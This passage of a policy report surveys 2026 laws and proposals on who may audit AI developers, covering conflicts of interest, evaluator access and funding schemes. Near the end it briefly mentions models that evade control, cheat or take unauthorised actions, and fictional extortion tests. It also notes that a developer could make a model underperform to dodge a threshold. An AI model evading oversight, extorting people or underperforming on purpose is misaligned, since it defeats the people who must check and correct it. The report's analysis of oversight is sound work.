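Researchers could look for a similar effect in AI when a tester starts charging developers, by comparing its scores before and after the change with those of a tester that doesn't charge. The result would be harder to interpret than that of the S&P study, because S&P and Moody's both judged whether a borrower would repay, while two AI rankings may measure different abilities or dangers. If a developer's scores rose more in the ranking that charged it, the payment might be the cause, but the developer might also have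 improved at the tasks in that ranking.

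## Laws and proposals of 2026 on who may evaluate AI models

In 2026 Illinois and California passed three laws on who may audit AI developers and how those auditors may earn their fees. The laws matter to anyone planning a public index because they define which conflicts of interest disqualify an evaluator. None of them ranks models or sets a pass mark on a benchmark.

| Law | Must developers have an audit? | Limits on the evaluator's money | Penalty for a bad evaluator | Main date |
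|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly for the largest | No financial interest in each other, no fee tied to results | None in the audit clause | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Market rates, no fee tied to results | Loss of state designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | No interest likely to impair independence | Removal from the state register | Registration from January 2029 |

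### Illinois: the developer picks its auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares it with earlier laws in California and New York, which use similar thresholds but don't require an independent audit.

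The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to publish a risk framework, follow it and report on each new model. The auditor doesn't have to test any models. The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. Two developers could therefore both pass even if one tolerates far more risk than the other, so nobody can turn the results into a ranking.

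Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", which plainly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer but may not cover one that sells it other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

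Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, with poor results. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Unlike the old Gujarat rules, the Illinois audit clause doesn't make a company change its auditor after a few years. It also doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work. An amendment could fix this fairly easily by having the state assign the auditors and collect their fees, since the state can already charge large developers for the cost of running the Act.

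The developer must publish each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The copy it must send to state officials is redacted too. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, according to Levi and colleagues. The larger sum is only 0.6% of the smallest revenue the audit rule covers.

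A less prominent clause requires large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part. This may help index publishers more than the audits do, because they could collect the summaries automatically instead of searching through company documents, as the Future of Life Institute's staff have to do.

### California: a voluntary scheme and a register

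Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with proven skill at assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. These organizations may charge the companies they assess but must not be controlled by them, and the agency can end an organization's designation over conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

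Applicants propose their own benchmarks. This lets a good tester use better methods than a state agency might prescribe, but two organizations could test the same model differently, and a buyer couldn't compare the results. State working groups may make the methods more consistent. By law, these groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies will help shape the standards, as they do at MLCommons.

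Earlier drafts came closer to creating an official rating. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version with minimum standards and a higher tier for systems that substantially exceeded them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a still earlier draft, under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A certificate would have been very valuable, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to volunteer for an audit.

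The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, though Illinois had made audits mandatory two months earlier.

Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California from January 2029 without joining a public register, and people can report a registered auditor's misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rule, which Arthur Andersen's consulting work would probably have violated, is broader than the one in Illinois because it also covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

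However, the legislature loosened the bill's limits on auditors working for companies they audit. A draft barred them from doing so within 12 months of an audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that the register, as proposed in an earlier draft, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

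SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, a public ranking of test scores is probably not a covered audit. Arena, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis could then keep ranking their own customers without registering.

### What evaluators can see and publish

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still learn little if the developer controls its access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed outside testing as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send questions to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. Contracts for deeper access were usually confidential, and developers could influence an assessment's timing, its scope and how much of it the evaluator published. Several of the writers work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research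 and Transluce, so they know these terms first-hand but would also benefit from better ones.

The public record is thin as a result. Developers' safety documents sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, and often leave out the methods. Developers also update their systems without letting evaluators retest them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outsiders can add expertise and independence. But its report says its member firms use outside assessment "where appropriate", alongside their own teams' risk assessments. Developers have some good reasons to keep control, since a thief could steal a model's weights from an evaluator who holds a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Illinois gives its auditors access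 to all the material they reasonably need, and lets developers impose similar precautions.

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when developers must use independent assessors, according to Koivula and Tlaie. The AI Act also gives the European Commission power to evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that specify what the Commission could demand, including model weights, the computers that run the model, and any access that the developer gives its own employees. An evaluator with this access could look for dangers that don't show up in a model's answers.

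Legal access to models is of little use without skilled testers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect these testers to be the scarcest resource, because most of the expertise is now in private companies. Two of them have worked on AI in government, at the National Security Agency and NIST. The three propose scholarships in return for public service, and stable careers so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working for a developer. In the meantime, strict rules on independence could leave very few candidates, because some testers have ties to developers or to effective altruism.

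### Hassabis's industry-funded regulator

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under his plan, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

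Under Hassabis's plan, a set of benchmarks would define which models the body covers, so test scores would have legal force. Illinois instead uses computing power and revenue, which are easier to check. A benchmark threshold would track ability more closely, but a developer whose model scored just above it could avoid the tests by making the model perform slightly worse.

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work, but object to several parts of the design. They compare industry funding to credit ratings, where borrowers pay the agencies that rate them. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest with a board on which public members outnumber industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that public members can develop conflicts of their own over time, which they call "composition drift". They also warn that other countries may not accept an American industry body as a judge of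 safety, and that spies would target any organization with early access to every leading model.

Their alternative divides the work into three parts. Funders outside the industry would pay to define what counts as safe, and developers would pay for shared testing software, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest organizations would run the evaluations. Developers would have to promise money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

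This is better than letting developers pay for everything through one body, but whoever builds the shared software harness still has a great deal of influence over the scores, even if somebody else writes the safety standard, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Industry could reasonably pay for the computers, but the evaluators should choose the settings.

Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a developer's processes and monitoring, because a test of one model at one moment soon goes out of date. This is a serious objection to using an index as a licence, since an index consists of such tests. They also propose publishing unclassified ratings while keeping sensitive findings secret, but if those ratings describe models, they will also go out of date.

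### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) gives the central role to the government testing center then called CAISI. Large developers would pay for a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. The center would also evaluate the most capable models before release, and organizations it certifies would periodically assess developers above certain "capability thresholds". OpenAI doesn't name a test or a score for those thresholds.

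Under OpenAI's proposal, the center could recommend changes to a model but couldn't block its release. If the center missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would still have to publish the center's findings and explain how it had responded. Federal agencies would also have to avoid models that had not been through a recognized evaluation, so a developer that skipped one could lose sales.

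In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as the center could keep up with new models. A single year of budget cuts could make a compulsory test optional in practice. Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a rival one that resembles the system for approving aircraft. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

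Khan's other main worry is timing. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a day, but there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers, and the certified assessors don't exist yet. Illinois could therefore lose its audits years before a federal replacement worked. OpenAI's blueprint does say that Congress should override the states only once the federal framework is "in place", and that the center should take on new duties only as it gains the staff and money for them. But "in place" could mean either passed or working. Congress could settle this by keeping state laws in force until the center has completed, say, ten evaluations.

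Khan also asks why the government should build a market of private assessors for roughly five leading developers, when its own staff might do the work faster and more independently. OpenAI had already argued that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and shouldn't depend on one gatekeeper. That is true of research on testing methods, but a market with five customers is bad for independence, because an assessor with two equal clients would lose half its income by offending one of them.

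### Private auditors with graded assurance

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for private auditors. They argue that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do this work alone, and that auditors should examine the whole company. A tester may find a developer's best-known model safe while the company runs a riskier version internally, or a change to the surrounding software may weaken the safeguards a week after the test. No model ranking in use today would reveal the riskier internal version, and a ranking based on testing each model once would miss the later change.

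The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more private information and more of the company, and the paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

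The levels grade the audit, not the company. A careless developer that opened all its files could receive a level 2 audit despite terrible findings, while a careful one with good findings might have only level 1. Buyers could easily mistake the level for a safety grade, so auditors would need to print the level and the conclusion together.

The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits, and three of the paper's writers work for METR. Many of the writers' organizations could sell or carry out the audits the paper recommends. But the proposal includes safeguards against bad auditors, such as waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

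Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Koivula and Tlaie had proposed one in July 2025, in which developers would pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company that spent $19 billion would pay about $10 million and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

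The experiment in Gujarat supports this design, since a common pool was part of the package that made auditors more honest. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and supply the first money, with an independent non-profit running the fund. The weakness is that developers would join voluntarily, so one that disliked its assessor could stop paying. A compulsory levy, or the multi-year commitments that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, would make that harder.

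### Risks that the laws cover but tests don't

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator can only report on dangers that somebody knows how to measure. The Illinois Act names three kinds of catastrophic risk, and existing tests cover them unevenly:

- **Expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.** Scale AI's DualChem and the Virology Capabilities Test measure some of the relevant knowledge, and FAR.AI and Gray Swan test safeguards.
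- **A cyberattack or serious crime by a model without human oversight.** ExploitBench and the simulated network attack used by Britain's AISI measure the ability to attack computers. Tests for extortion mostly use fictional scenarios.
- **A model that evades its developer's or user's control.** Rankings of cheating and unauthorised actions come closest, but a model that deletes the wrong file is a long way from one that escapes control.

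Khan finds the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint. Two of its four main risks are loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. There is no accepted way to measure either. OpenAI asks the government center to make it an urgent priority to develop methods for assessing recursive self-improvement with developers and outside researchers, which means the companies being tested would help design the tests.

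Other harms fall outside most of these laws altogether. Brundage and colleagues compared California's earlier law (SB 53), New York's law and the EU code with four categories of risk:

| Risk | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Covered |
| Theft of models or data | Covered | Covered |
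| Social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI | Not covered | Partly covered |

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for leaving out privacy, discrimination and fraud, but concedes that a short list of extreme risks is easier to administer.

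That concession is reasonable in a new audit law, which can't cover everything at first. It would not be reasonable in a public index, because a school choosing a chatbot needs to know about emotional dependence at least as much as about nerve agents.
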